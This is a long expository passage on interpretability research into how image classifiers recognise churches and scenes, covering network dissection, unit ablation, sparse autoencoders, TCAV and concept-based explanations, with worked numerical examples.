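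Researchers still use cue-conflict images despite the criticism. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) includes them among six measures of how closely a network resembles human vision, with a human shape bias of about 96% as the reference. The same paper cites a finding that filtering fine detail out of an ordinary classifier's input partly reproduces the higher shape bias of image-generating models. This filtering removes much of the texture, so a higher shape bias may simply result from losing texture information.

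### No published figure for churches

None of the main results includes churches. The 16 categories in the 2018 and 2025 experiments contain no building, and none of the categories that Kim and colleagues name is a church. However, Burgert and colleagues ran their test separately on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, one of which is "church". Averaged over classes, the basic ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy when texture was weakened and 24% when local shape was disrupted. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. Burgert and colleagues give examples of classes at the extremes but no figure for church.

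One of its examples, "stone wall", is a neighbour of church. Like "corn" and "spider's web", it depended unusually little on local shape. That makes sense, because a shuffled photograph of a stone wall still looks like a stone wall. A shuffled photograph of a church keeps the stonework, which is also evidence for "castle" and "monastery", but loses the outline of the steeple. Church is therefore probably among the 88%, but this is a guess.

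The results from 16 broad categories may also understate the role of texture for churches. With texture weakened, the basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on the broad categories but only 62% on the full list. Some of this gap may be because the 800 photographs were mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence. But the full list also requires finer distinctions, such as telling a church from a monastery, and surface detail may matter more for these than for telling a cat from a truck.

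### One object on a grey background

The experiments so far concern objects, whereas Places treats the outside of a church as a scene. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) tested how much a single object reveals about its scene. They used LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL3.5, two models that answer written questions about pictures, and 2,392 objects from 1,004 photographs of eight kinds of scene: bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens, living rooms, coasts, forests, mountains and skylines. The models received each object once in its full photograph and once alone, with everything else replaced by grey. They had to choose the scene from the eight kinds, say whether it was indoors or outdoors, and pick the object's name from eight options.

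| Correct answers | LLaVA, full photograph | LLaVA, object alone | InternVL, full photograph | InternVL, object alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 96.2% | 58.6% | 97.0% | 53.4% |
| Object's name | 62% | 71% | 91% | 76% |

Guessing would give 12.5% on both tasks, so the models can infer a good deal about the scene from one object, but often not enough to identify it. Many of the wrong answers were reasonable. When any scene in which that kind of object occurred in the collection counted as correct, the scores for objects alone rose to 85.5% for LLaVA and 84.7% for InternVL. From the object alone, LLaVA also told indoors from outdoors 93.8% of the time, and InternVL did so 85.0% of the time.

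Vilas and colleagues then examined which objects helped most. The best predictor of whether the models named the scene correctly was an object's specificity, meaning the proportion of all pictures containing the object that show that scene. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer in both models. The object's size and its frequency, the proportion of pictures of the scene that contain it, also helped. Size mattered most for telling indoors from outdoors, where an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 6 for LLaVA and 3 for InternVL. If the same pattern holds for churches, a steeple should be a strong cue, because most pictures that contain one show a church. Trees may be just as common in church photographs, but they are far less specific because they also appear in many other scenes.

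When LLaVA misnamed an object shown alone, it still chose the correct scene 41.8% of the time, and InternVL did so 31.0% of the time. A model might similarly answer "church" because of a steeple that it would call a lighthouse.

This experiment tests whether an object is enough to identify a scene, not whether the model uses that object when the whole scene is visible. A model that can recognise a kitchen from a stove alone may still rely on the cupboards when both are in view. The written question also included a warning that the background was missing and an instruction to go by the object. An ordinary image classifier cannot be given such a warning, so if it mislabels a steeple on a grey background, the cause could be either the missing church or the unfamiliar background.

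## Measurements inside the network: units that respond to objects, and what happens without them

Altering a photograph can show that the church score depends on a steeple, but not which parts of the network respond to the steeple. To find those parts, researchers measure individual units. The units aren't labelled, so researchers first have to work out what each one responds to, and then whether any class score depends on that unit.

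### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) examines whether a network trained to recognise scenes also learns to detect objects in them, such as beds and paintings, that its training labels don't name. The network was an AlexNet trained on 2.4 million pictures, each labelled only as one of 205 kinds of scene, such as a bedroom or an art gallery.

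One experiment began with photographs in which people had outlined every object. A program removed the objects one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal least reduced the network's score for the correct scene, until the network changed its label. The most reduced bedroom images that the network still recognised contained the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. For bookstores, 96% of these images contained a bookcase. The network therefore seems to depend heavily on certain objects, although each removal also leaves a gap in the image that may affect the score.

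Next they examined the 256 units of the network's last convolutional layer. For each unit they collected the 60 pictures that activated it most, out of about 200,000, and cut out the regions that caused the response. Workers on Mechanical Turk named what the regions had in common, marked those that did not fit, and said whether the theme was a colour, a texture, a surface, an object part, an object or a whole scene. To catch careless work, the team mixed in three pictures that clearly did not belong.

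To find the regions, the team placed small random patches at about 5,000 positions in each picture and recorded how the unit's value changed. The regions averaged 72 pixels wide, although a unit in this layer can in theory respond to a region 195 pixels wide. A bright cell in a heat map may therefore reflect less of its surroundings than the network's design allows, at least in AlexNet.

Many of the units responded to objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. The count does not separate churches from other buildings. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet had fewer object units overall, but 15 of them responded to dogs, because dogs are common among ImageNet's labels.

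The other 115 units of the scene network matched no object. Zhou and colleagues suggest that either the network had not finished learning or these units represent scenes through textures or parts. They accept that the network may combine such features with objects, so the result does not show that it recognises scenes by objects alone.

Some objects had many units that responded to them, and others had none. To explain this, the team used 8,220 annotated photographs of the same 205 kinds of scene. The number of units per object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared in the photographs. The correlation was 0.84 with the object's usefulness, measured as the number of scene categories for which it was the best single predictor. Walls appear in so many kinds of scene that they help little in telling them apart, whereas a bed is strong evidence of a bedroom.

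This fits the way training strengthens any feature that separates the labels, whether steeples or trees. However, the correlations do not show whether the class scores depend on the units, because neither calculation used the scores.

### Matching units to concepts by overlap

The 60 pictures that activate a unit most reveal little about its weaker responses, and labelling by hand is slow. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the matching of units to visual concepts. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied a version of the method to a VGG-16 trained on Places365.

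In the 2020 version, a unit counts as active at a position if its value there is in the top 1% of all its values, taken over every position in every test photograph. (The 2017 version used the top 0.5%.) A separate segmentation network outlines objects, parts, materials and colours in the same photographs, 1,825 concepts in all. The match between a unit and a concept is the overlap ratio, also called intersection over union:

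```
overlap = positions where the unit is active AND the concept is present
          -------------------------------------------------------------
          positions where the unit is active OR the concept is present
```

Suppose ten photographs are each divided into a 10-by-10 grid, giving 1,000 positions, and the unit is active at 10 of them. If steeples cover 18 positions and 7 of the active positions lie on a steeple, the unit's activity and the steeples together cover 10 + 18 − 7 = 21 positions, so the overlap is 7/21, or 33%. If trees cover 60 positions and 2 of the active positions lie on a tree, the overlap is 2/68, or 3%. The unit is named after the concept with the highest overlap, here "steeple". Both studies disregarded matches below about 4%.

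The area a concept covers limits the score. If sky covers 250 of the 1,000 positions and a unit is active at only 10, all of them sky, the overlap is at most 10/250, or 4%. A low score can therefore come from a unit that responds to many other things, or from one that responds reliably to a small part of something large.

VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 units. Those that passed the threshold matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched 25 parts but only 28 kinds of object.

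One unit in the last layer matched airplanes with an overlap of 9.0%, although none of the scene labels names an airplane. Planes are probably rare in a collection that covers 365 kinds of scene, yet the threshold makes every unit active at 1% of positions. If planes covered 0.1% of positions, a 9% overlap would mean that the unit was active over 91% of the planes' area, but that 91% of its active positions lay elsewhere. Errors by the segmentation network may also account for some of the mismatch, since its own overlap with the correct outlines averages only 23.4% for objects.

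The unit's strongest responses are a better guide. Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet by classifying a picture as a plane if the unit's highest value exceeded 23.4. This rule separated airliners and warplanes from everything else with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the share of planes it accepted and the share of other pictures it rejected. That is impressive for a single unit with no training on plane labels, but the unit is not a dependable detector. If both shares were 85.6%, only about one in 85 of the ImageNet pictures that the rule accepted would show a plane, because 998 of the 1,000 classes are something else.

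In 2017, Bau and colleagues also had people check the automatic names given to units in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Raters saw 15 highlighted pictures for each unit and said whether a given phrase described most of them. The test included only units for which raters had already accepted a human description. In the last convolutional layer, a second group of raters accepted the human descriptions for 91% of these units and the automatic names for 71%. In the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%, partly because the list of concepts had few words for simple patterns.

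### Ski resorts without their units

A unit that responds to snow could still have no effect on the label, like the tree map with a weight of 0 in the first section. To test each unit's effect, Bau and colleagues switched off the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 one at a time, by setting the unit's output to zero without retraining the network. They measured how much worse the network became at telling one scene class from all the others, and ranked the units by their importance for that class.

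For ski resorts, the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The team then removed whole groups of units. They ranked the units on training pictures and measured the effect of removing them on separate validation pictures, so that chance features of the validation pictures could not influence the ranking.

| Units of the last convolutional layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Naming the scene among all 365 |
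|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 0.27% |

The first column shows balanced accuracy, which makes the losses look smaller than they are. If the network never mistook another scene for a ski resort, 81.4% would mean it recognised about 63% of ski resorts, 64.0% would mean 28%, and 53.5% would mean 7%.

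Without the 20 units, the network still classified most other scenes as well as before. Average accuracy over the 365 classes fell by 0.7 percentage points. Misclassifying every ski resort image could account for at most 0.27 points of that, so accuracy on some other classes must also have fallen, but the overall loss was small.

The pattern holds for the other classes. When the team removed the 20 most important units for each class in turn, the network's accuracy at recognising that class fell to 53.0% on average. When they kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, it fell by 3.6 points on average. The 365 classes include church scenes, but these averages don't show how accuracy changed for them. The article names important units for ski resorts and bedrooms, but not for any church class.

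These results are much stronger evidence than overlap or correlation that the network uses these units, because the researchers changed something inside the network and its labels changed. But they do not show that 20 units are enough to tell a ski resort from a similar scene, such as a snowy mountain. That task is harder, and a score averaged over all the other classes barely measures it. Most of those 364 classes contain no snow, so a network that detected little besides snow and mountains would do well on this test.

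Removing units one at a time can also miss features that two units both detect, just as covering one tower of a two-towered church did. Two interchangeable steeple units would each rank low in importance, even though removing both might stop the network from recognising most churches.

The same study used the units to examine an adversarial attack, a change to a picture that is too small to see but changes the label the network gives it. The attack made the network label a picture of a ski resort "bedroom". Units for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less to the altered picture, while units for beds, heads and sofas responded more, in places where there were none. Across 1,000 attacked pictures, the units whose responses changed most were those most important for the old and new labels. This supports the view that the labels depend on these units, but it also shows that a "bed"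 unit can be highly active when there is no bed in the picture.

### What a unit's name leaves out

The claim that the network recognises ski resorts by snow combines two findings. Ablation shows that a certain unit matters for the ski resort label, and overlap suggests that the unit responds to snow. If the unit also responds to white walls or clouds, removing it takes away those responses as well. Ablation results don't depend on how the units are named, so they can't show whether the names are correct.

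The names can come only from the list. In one case the 2017 method called a unit "crosswalk" that a person had described as "horizontal lines". To cover parts of objects, the 2020 list also includes the top, bottom, left and right half of each object. If such a list has no word for "steeple", the method might label a unit that responds to steeples "top half of building", or find no match for it. A unit without a name may therefore respond to something specific that isn't on the list.

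A unit can also match several concepts. Bau and colleagues note this in their 2017 paper but report only the best match. In the worked example, a second concept with an overlap of 30% would describe the unit almost as well as "steeple", but the results table would omit it.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues found that units which most clearly matched a named concept were important for many classes, while units important for only one class, or for none, matched concepts less well. A unit for trees, for example, could help to identify parks, forests and ski resorts. A unit that matters only for churches is less likely to match a named concept clearly, so an explanation that lists only the named units could leave out the features most specific to churches.

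Even when a unit is named correctly, the name does not show whether the unit responds to a core feature of the scene or a spurious cue. For example, trees are among the four most important matches for ski resorts, but the measurement cannot show whether trees count as part of a ski resort.

### A network that draws churches

The 2020 paper also contains an experiment on churches, using a generator rather than a classifier. The generator was trained on 1.26 million photographs of church exteriors and turns a list of random numbers into a new picture of a church. Bau and colleagues used overlap to find the 20 units in one of its layers that best matched trees in the finished pictures, and set them to zero. This reduced the number of tree pixels in 10,000 generated pictures by 53.3%. The buildings stayed the same, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had stood in front of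 them.

Forcing 20 door units to be active at chosen positions made doors appear in buildings, most readily where there had been a window, but hardly ever in a tree or the sky. In a painting program based on the same generator, activating dome units replaced a steeple with a dome.

A tree unit in a classifier responds to a tree already in the photograph, whereas one in a generator helps to produce the tree. This generator still produces churches when its tree units are removed, which shows that it handles trees and buildings partly separately. That doesn't show that a classifier can recognise a church without trees. Generated pairs of pictures, with and without trees, might help to test this if someone ran a classifier on them and compared the church scores.

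### Units with several meanings

Training rewards a network for correct labels, not for units that people can name. The two-map network could store different numbers and still give the same scores. On the example photograph, the averages were 1 for "tower" and 1.5 for "stone wall", and the church weights were 2 and 0.5, so the score was 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.75. If the network instead stored the sum of the averages, 2.5, and the wall average minus the tower average, 0.5, then church weights of 1.25 and −0.75 would give the same score: 1.25 × 2.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 2.75. The two versions give equal scores for every photograph, but in the second, neither stored number stands for a tower or a wall.

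In 2017, Bau and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of all of them. The next layer could undo this rotation exactly, so the network's labels would stay the same. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The original units match nameable concepts far more often than arbitrary mixtures do, which is a good reason to study them. But mixing two concepts in one unit need not change the network's labels, so some mixing is to be expected.

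Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have units. Suppose a layer has only two values with which to record a tower, a tree and a boat, and uses these pairs:

```
tower (1, 0)     tree (-0.5, 0.87)     boat (-0.5, -0.87)
```

The first value responds to all three objects, and the second rises for trees and falls for boats. A later layer can still detect a tower by multiplying the two values by the tower's pair, 1 and 0, and adding the products. The result is 1 for a tower and −0.5 for a tree or a boat, which rectification turns into 0. If a tower and a tree appear together, the pairs add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the calculations for tower and tree both give 0.5, a weaker signal but still a positive one. The scheme works as long as few of the recorded things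 appear at once.

If networks do this, examining single units is the wrong way to look for features. The features would be directions, such as the tower's pair, and there could be more of them than units. Researchers can derive directions from their own example pictures of a concept, as a later section describes. Sparse autoencoders are the main current attempt to find directions without choosing the concepts first.

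### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of a finished one. Its first half, the encoder, turns a list of activations e into a list of codes z, which is usually longer and mostly made up of zeros. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations from the codes:

```
z  = s( W_enc (e - b) + b_enc )
e' = W_dec z + b
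training minimises   |e - e'|²  +  λ × (penalty for active codes)
```

The function s sets negative values to 0. In some versions it keeps only a fixed number of the largest values, 32 for example, which can replace the penalty. Each code has its own column in W_dec, and that column is its direction. In the example above, a sparse autoencoder with three codes could recover the pairs for tower, tree and boat from the two mixed values. (Papers usually call the codes "features", but here a feature is a property of the photograph.)

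The penalty encourages explanations with few active codes. It doesn't refer to human concepts, so a person or a language model has to name each code afterwards, usually from the pictures that activate it most. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists several known problems with the resulting codes. One concept may split into several codes, such as one for slate spires and another for stone towers. A general code may fail to activate in cases that more specialised codes cover, so a "building" code might not activate for churches. Things that often occur together, such as steeples and graveyards, may share a code.

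### Can anyone tell what the codes mean?

Four studies from 2026 tested such codes on vision transformers and related image encoders, not on scene classifiers like the VGG-16. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) combined three types of sparse autoencoder with three encoders and three image datasets. In all 27 combinations, the rebuilt activations reproduced most of the variance in the originals (R² between 0.89 and 0.99).

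To test whether the codes were understandable, the team first used a model to describe small patches of pictures in words. A language model then received the descriptions for five pictures that strongly activated a code, along with the code's value on every patch, and generated an explanation of what the code stood for. It used this explanation to predict the code's values on ten other pictures. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values, so 1 is perfect. Average scores for the 27 combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Codes that together reproduce nearly all of a network's activations can therefore be very hard to describe individually.

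Part of the problem may be the test itself, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, because a vague description of a patch leads to a vague guess. They also asked 16 people to do the same task for two codes. The people's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the model's across 14 pictures, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. People did no better than the model. They averaged 0.51 against the model's 0.66 for a code that both described as branches, and 0.63 against 0.88 for one that responded to water.

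*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) used an easier test. GPT-5.6-Terra received two similar pictures and an explanation of a code, and had to choose the picture that activated the code more strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. The test used 1,000 codes for each combination of picture collection and encoder.

| Explanation of the code | Correct choices, lowest to highest of eight combinations |
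|---|---|
| Written description | 59.0% to 74.1% |
| Pictures with high values | 61.0% to 74.7% |
| Pictures with high values and pictures with low values | 67.9% to 76.9% |
| The same, plus pictures rebuilt after changing the code | 69.2% to 76.2% |

The rebuilt pictures improved the result in seven of the eight combinations, by at most 1.8 points. The written descriptions did worst, although they are what readers of explanations usually get. Even the best combination, a strong model with plenty of examples, was wrong about a quarter of the time. Gu and colleagues also excluded codes with more than 20% of their activity in the background. That makes sense for a study of birds and cars, but it makes the test a poor guide to codes for cues such as trees beside a church.

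Background codes seem especially easy to misname. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of naming codes. In the usual way, a model that can answer questions about pictures describes what the pictures that most activate a code have in common. In the other, called steering, the researchers give the model a blank white picture and add the code's direction to its internal activations, and the model describes what it "sees". For one code, the usual method produced a description of a bird on a branch among blossoms, whereas steering produced one of intertwining branches with dark berries.

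The team examined the 300 codes for which the two methods differed most on one measure of quality. Given only the active regions of the pictures, the model InternVL3 described a background code as an animal in 19 cases. Given whole pictures with the active regions highlighted, it did so in 125. Steering never produced this mistake. The team chose these codes because the methods differed on them, so the numbers are not error rates for codes in general. In a test with artificial pictures made from the descriptions, steering's descriptions were worse overall at predicting what activates a code. Combining the two methods gave the best names. The mistake matters for churches because a code for yew trees whose strongest pictures all show churchyards could easily be named "church".

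### Changing the picture, changing the code

Klotz and colleagues tested codes by changing one thing in a picture, as one might remove a steeple from a church photograph. They used 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differed in a single attribute, such as a plain or spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which an image generator had removed one kind of object. For each attribute or object, they first searched for the code, or group of up to three codes, whose activity best matched human annotations. If the codes were matched to the right object, they should switch off when it is removed.

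Trained autoencoders passed this test far more often than untrained ones. But larger lists of codes, which usually matched the annotations better, often responded less reliably to the edits. With one common type of autoencoder trained on birds, the match improved up to 2,048 codes, while the response to edits peaked early and then dropped sharply. With more codes to choose from, the search finds more that are active in the right pictures but respond to something other than what was annotated. The code that best matched "sports ball", for instance, was most active in four pictures of tennis, one of which showed no visible ball.

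The codes also recovered only part of the information in the encoder's activations. On the bird pictures, all the types did much worse than simple classifiers that read the attributes directly from those activations. When a picture was edited, codes matched to things the edit was supposed to leave unchanged still switched on or off, on average, in 12% of cases for everyday scenes and 21% for birds. This could be due to the codes or to flaws in the edited pictures. The team estimates that up to about 10% of the bird pairs may contain faulty edits.

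Gu and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, changing a code and observing the result. Because a rebuilt set of activations always contains some error, they kept the encoder's original activations and added only the difference that the code makes:

```
new activations = old activations + (g - 1) × z_k × w_k
```

Here z_k is the value of code k, w_k is its direction, and g is the scaling factor, so g = 1 changes nothing. Another network then turned the new activations into a picture to show the effect. For example, increasing one code in pictures of birds made the tail feathers whiter.

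The codes did not always respond as intended. Monitored codes that describe single patches of a picture moved in the intended direction 64.4% of the time. Those that describe the whole picture, which the team steered through combinations of patch codes, did so 87.0% of the time. The paper attributes the failures to limits of both the autoencoders and the network that generates the pictures. A researcher who has found a code for steeples therefore could not count on being able to turn it up or down.

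The main tests in these four studies measure how codes respond, but not how they affect labels. In an experiment like the ski-resort one, researchers would switch off a steeple code in a scene classifier and count the churches that the network no longer recognises. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing codes improved a model's image classification, so codes can affect labels. They add that a changed label does not show which visual property the code represents.

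## Steeple, cross, bell tower: explanations of the church label by named parts

Three recent studies explain the church label by parts that people can name, such as a steeple or a bell tower. Only one of them removed those parts from photographs to see the effect. Each study has to connect words with the network's activations, and its explanations can be no more reliable than that connection.

### A direction for "steeple"

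The best-known way to connect a network's activations to a named part is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. A researcher studying steeples collects pictures of steeples and some random pictures, runs the network on both sets and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector for "steeple". Subtracting the average activations of the random pictures from those of the steeple pictures usually gives a similar vector with less work.

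In the two-map network of the first section, the activations can be reduced to two numbers, the averages of the "tower" and "stone wall" maps. Suppose these are 1.3 and 1.1 for the steeple pictures and 0.5 and 0.5 for the random ones. The steeple vector is then (0.8, 0.6). It has a large stone-wall part because the steeples in the pictures stand on stone churches. To find the concept's influence on a label, one multiplies the gradient of the class score by the vector, which gives the rate at which the score rises as the activations move in the steeple direction:

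```
church:     2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.9
monastery:  1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6   = 1.4
```

The TCAV score is the share of test pictures for which this rate is positive. In the two-map network the gradient is the same for every picture, so "steeple" scores 100% for both church and monastery. A pure stone-wall vector, (0, 1), would also score 100% for church, although its rate is only 0.5. The TCAV score therefore shows how consistently a concept raises a label's score, but not by how much. As with ablation, the result depends on whether the label's score or its probability is used. With the probability of "church", stone wall would drop from 100% to 0%.

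Visual-TCAV, which applies Integrated Gradients to feature maps, measures the size of the effect. It weights each map by its part in the concept vector, keeps only the positions where the concept seems to be present, and adds up the results. This gives one importance score per photograph and a heat map of where the concept was found.

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, raise several objections to TCAV. The method uses gradients, which describe the effect of small changes, but a steeple is either present or absent. It also assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction, which may not hold if slender spires and squat square towers activate different units. Nor does a TCAV score show whether every picture labelled "church" has a steeple, or whether every picture with a steeple gets that label. A steeple could be sufficient for the label without being necessary.

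### Steeples and cloisters edited out of photographs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet (VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and ConvNeXt). They mainly wanted to know whether computer-generated pictures could replace real ones as examples of a concept. They paired 41 concepts with ImageNet classes. For "church", they chose the steeple and the cloister, a covered walk around a courtyard, and used 50 church photographs.

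The table gives their results for church before any editing. Each number is an average over two late layers from each of the four networks.

| Example pictures of the concept | Steeple, TCAV | Cloister, TCAV | Steeple, Visual-TCAV | Cloister, Visual-TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.995 | 0.789 | 0.111 | 0.070 |
| Generated by Flux 1.1 | 0.982 | 0.929 | 0.112 | 0.075 |
| Generated by GPT-Image-1 | 0.979 | 0.710 | 0.082 | 0.015 |
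| Generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.985 | 0.840 | 0.067 | 0.054 |

Moving the activations in the steeple direction raised the church score almost every time. But most pictures of steeples also show churches, so the direction may partly represent churches in general. With real example pictures, steeple also scored higher than cloister on Visual-TCAV, but both scores varied by about 0.05 across networks and layers, which is more than the difference between them.

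A high importance score doesn't make something a core feature either. In the same study, "guitarist" scored 0.149 for the label "electric guitar", higher than "steeple" scored for "church", although a guitarist is not part of a guitar.

The measured importance of cloisters depended heavily on the example pictures used to define "cloister". It was less than a quarter as high with GPT-Image-1's pictures as with real ones, although the networks and the church photographs were the same. The vector from GPT-Image-1's pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.39 with the vector from real ones, compared with 0.85 for Flux and 0.89 for Stable Diffusion.

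Astolfi and colleagues then had GPT-Image-1 edit the photographs to remove a concept completely while keeping the rest of the picture as similar as possible. This produced one set of church photographs without steeples and another without cloisters. They measured how far the concept's importance and the probability of the class fell. Across all concepts and networks, the two drops had a rank correlation of 0.656, so when a concept's importance fell more, the probability of the class also tended to fall more. Most of the changes in importance were close to zero, and the average was 0.031.

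The paper does not report separately how much the church probability drops when the steeple is removed. The pooled correlation is a poor substitute, because a church without its steeple is still a church, while for some of the other pairs, such as stone and "stone wall" or sphere and "golf ball", removing the concept leaves little of the object. For those pairs, importance and probability would be expected to fall together.

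Part of the correlation may also be built into the method. Integrated Gradients divides the network's output, so when the output falls for any reason, there is less to assign to any concept. Astolfi and colleagues use the correlation to check that the editing worked, which is a weaker claim than saying that importance scores measure what a network uses.

An image editor may also change more than the steeple. It has to fill in a new roofline and the sky behind it, and it may smooth the stonework, shift the colours or redraw the trees. Any of these changes could lower the church probability. To estimate this effect, the editor could remove a parked car from the same photographs, and the resulting drop could be subtracted from the drop measured for the steeple. The cloister edits might serve a similar purpose in photographs with no cloister in view, where a perfect editor would change nothing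 and any drop in the church probability would come from the editor.

### Concept vectors that follow something else

Researchers usually judge a concept vector by how well it separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke showed in *Probing the Probes* (2025) that a vector can do well on this test even when it was trained on no examples of the concept.

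They worked with a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, including buildings, cars and horses. For each object, they trained an ordinary vector on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then found 50 other pictures without the object that this vector misclassified as containing it, and used them as the positive examples for a second vector. For horses, these might be pictures of empty paddocks. They tested both vectors on new pictures, half of which contained the object, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the ordinary vectors were right 81% of the time and the second vectors 74%.

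The two vectors for an object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room. Some of this similarity is expected, because the pictures used to learn the second vector were selected using the first. But the second vector's accuracy shows how well an object can be predicted from its surroundings alone. A "steeple" vector could pass the usual test by responding to churchyards, stone walls or tall buildings against the sky.

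Heat maps for the "building" vector often highlighted an upper corner of the picture. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the vector was responding to sky, as a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors. But a real sky detector should highlight the whole sky, so they also suggest that the way convolution treats the edges of a picture may give the network information about where the corners are. Vectors that give each unit the same weight at every position were much less prone to this fault. Visual-TCAV builds its vectors that way, which may protect it from this fault, though not from responding to a church's surroundings, such as a churchyard.

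They also tested whether these imperfect vectors still gave sensible TCAV scores. For "dog", the scores were around 70% for ImageNet's dog breeds and close to 50% for most unrelated classes. An irrelevant concept should therefore score about 50%, not 0%, which makes the 79% for cloisters less impressive. In several other late layers, the dog breeds did not stand out, so a low score may only mean that the researcher picked the wrong layer.

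### Dividing the church score among named concepts

TCAV takes one concept at a time. Interpretable basis decomposition, a method for scene and object classifiers that average their last feature maps, considers several together. It writes the label's weights as a sum of concept vectors, each with its own multiplier. It picks the concept whose vector fits the weights best, then the one that best fits what is left, and so on. Each concept's share of the score is its multiplier times the strength of that concept in the photograph.

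The church weights in the two-map network are 2 for tower and 0.5 for stone wall. With a clean steeple vector of (1, 0) and a wall vector of (0, 1), the weights equal 2 times the steeple vector plus 0.5 times the wall vector. With the steeple vector found above, (0.8, 0.6), they equal 2.5 times the steeple vector minus the wall vector. The shares for the example photograph, whose averages are 1 and 1.5, are as follows.

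| Steeple vector | Share of steeple | Share of stone wall | Church score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 4.25 | −1.5 | 2.75 |

Both rows add up exactly to the church score, but the stone wall counts for "church" in the first and against it in the second. The steeple vector in the second row already contains a good deal of wall, so the wall's own share is negative to offset the excess. The shares can therefore add up exactly even when the parts are misnamed. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili add that picking concepts one after another can give inaccurate and unstable results.

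Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, decompose the activations instead of the score. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases for things one might see in such pictures, without using the class name. The vision-language model CLIP then estimates where each phrase applies. To do this, the program draws a small red circle at each point of a grid and measures how well the marked picture matches the phrase. The values go into a table S, with a row for each position and a column for each phrase. The program then looks for one direction per phrase, collected in W, so that together they reproduce the network's activations A:

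```
choose W, with no negative entries, to minimise  |A - S × Wᵀ|²
```

The program does not change the classifier. For a new photograph, it keeps the directions fixed and works out how much of each is present at each position.

For ImageNet's church class, the named concepts include "brick exterior", "bell tower" and "interior chandeliers". The church pictures probably come from the ResNet-34 used in the main ImageNet experiments. The paper shows a handful of these pictures as illustrations and reports no test on churches alone. Because ImageNet puts the inside and outside of a church in one class, a network trained on it may need two quite different sets of features for the same label. A chandelier would be a spurious cue by most definitions, since concert halls and palaces have them too.

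Akash and colleagues tested their concepts inside the network, by removing the most important ones from the rebuilt activations and measuring how much the classifier's performance fell. The average score over 500 ImageNet classes was 0.902, where a higher score means greater damage. A rival method that produces concepts without names scored 0.939. When they replaced the language-based table with one that the program learned freely, the score fell to 0.507, so the phrases help to find directions that matter for the labels.

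Such a test cannot confirm that the direction called "bell tower" responds to bell towers, for the same reason that unit ablation cannot confirm a unit's name. The percentage printed beside each concept is its share in rebuilding the activations, so a concept can have a high percentage without adding much to the church score. On skin photographs, the named concepts mostly marked the edge of a lesion and the skin around it instead of the interior that a doctor would examine. On a vision transformer, the area marked for phrases such as "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline.

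### One church, described by people who could not see all of it

Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, had people name the parts. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 network on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For a given photograph and layer, they grouped feature maps that were active in the same region and added up each group's Grad-CAM weights to measure its importance. They dropped every map with a negative weight, so their explanations could not include evidence against the label.

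They then turned the regions into a guessing game. A player saw only the part of the photograph that a group of maps highlighted, guessed what the picture showed, and typed in the features that had led to the guess. Players could uncover more of the picture but lost points for doing so. The team used five correctly labelled photographs per class and nine layers, which gave 1,954 regions, and 210 people took part.

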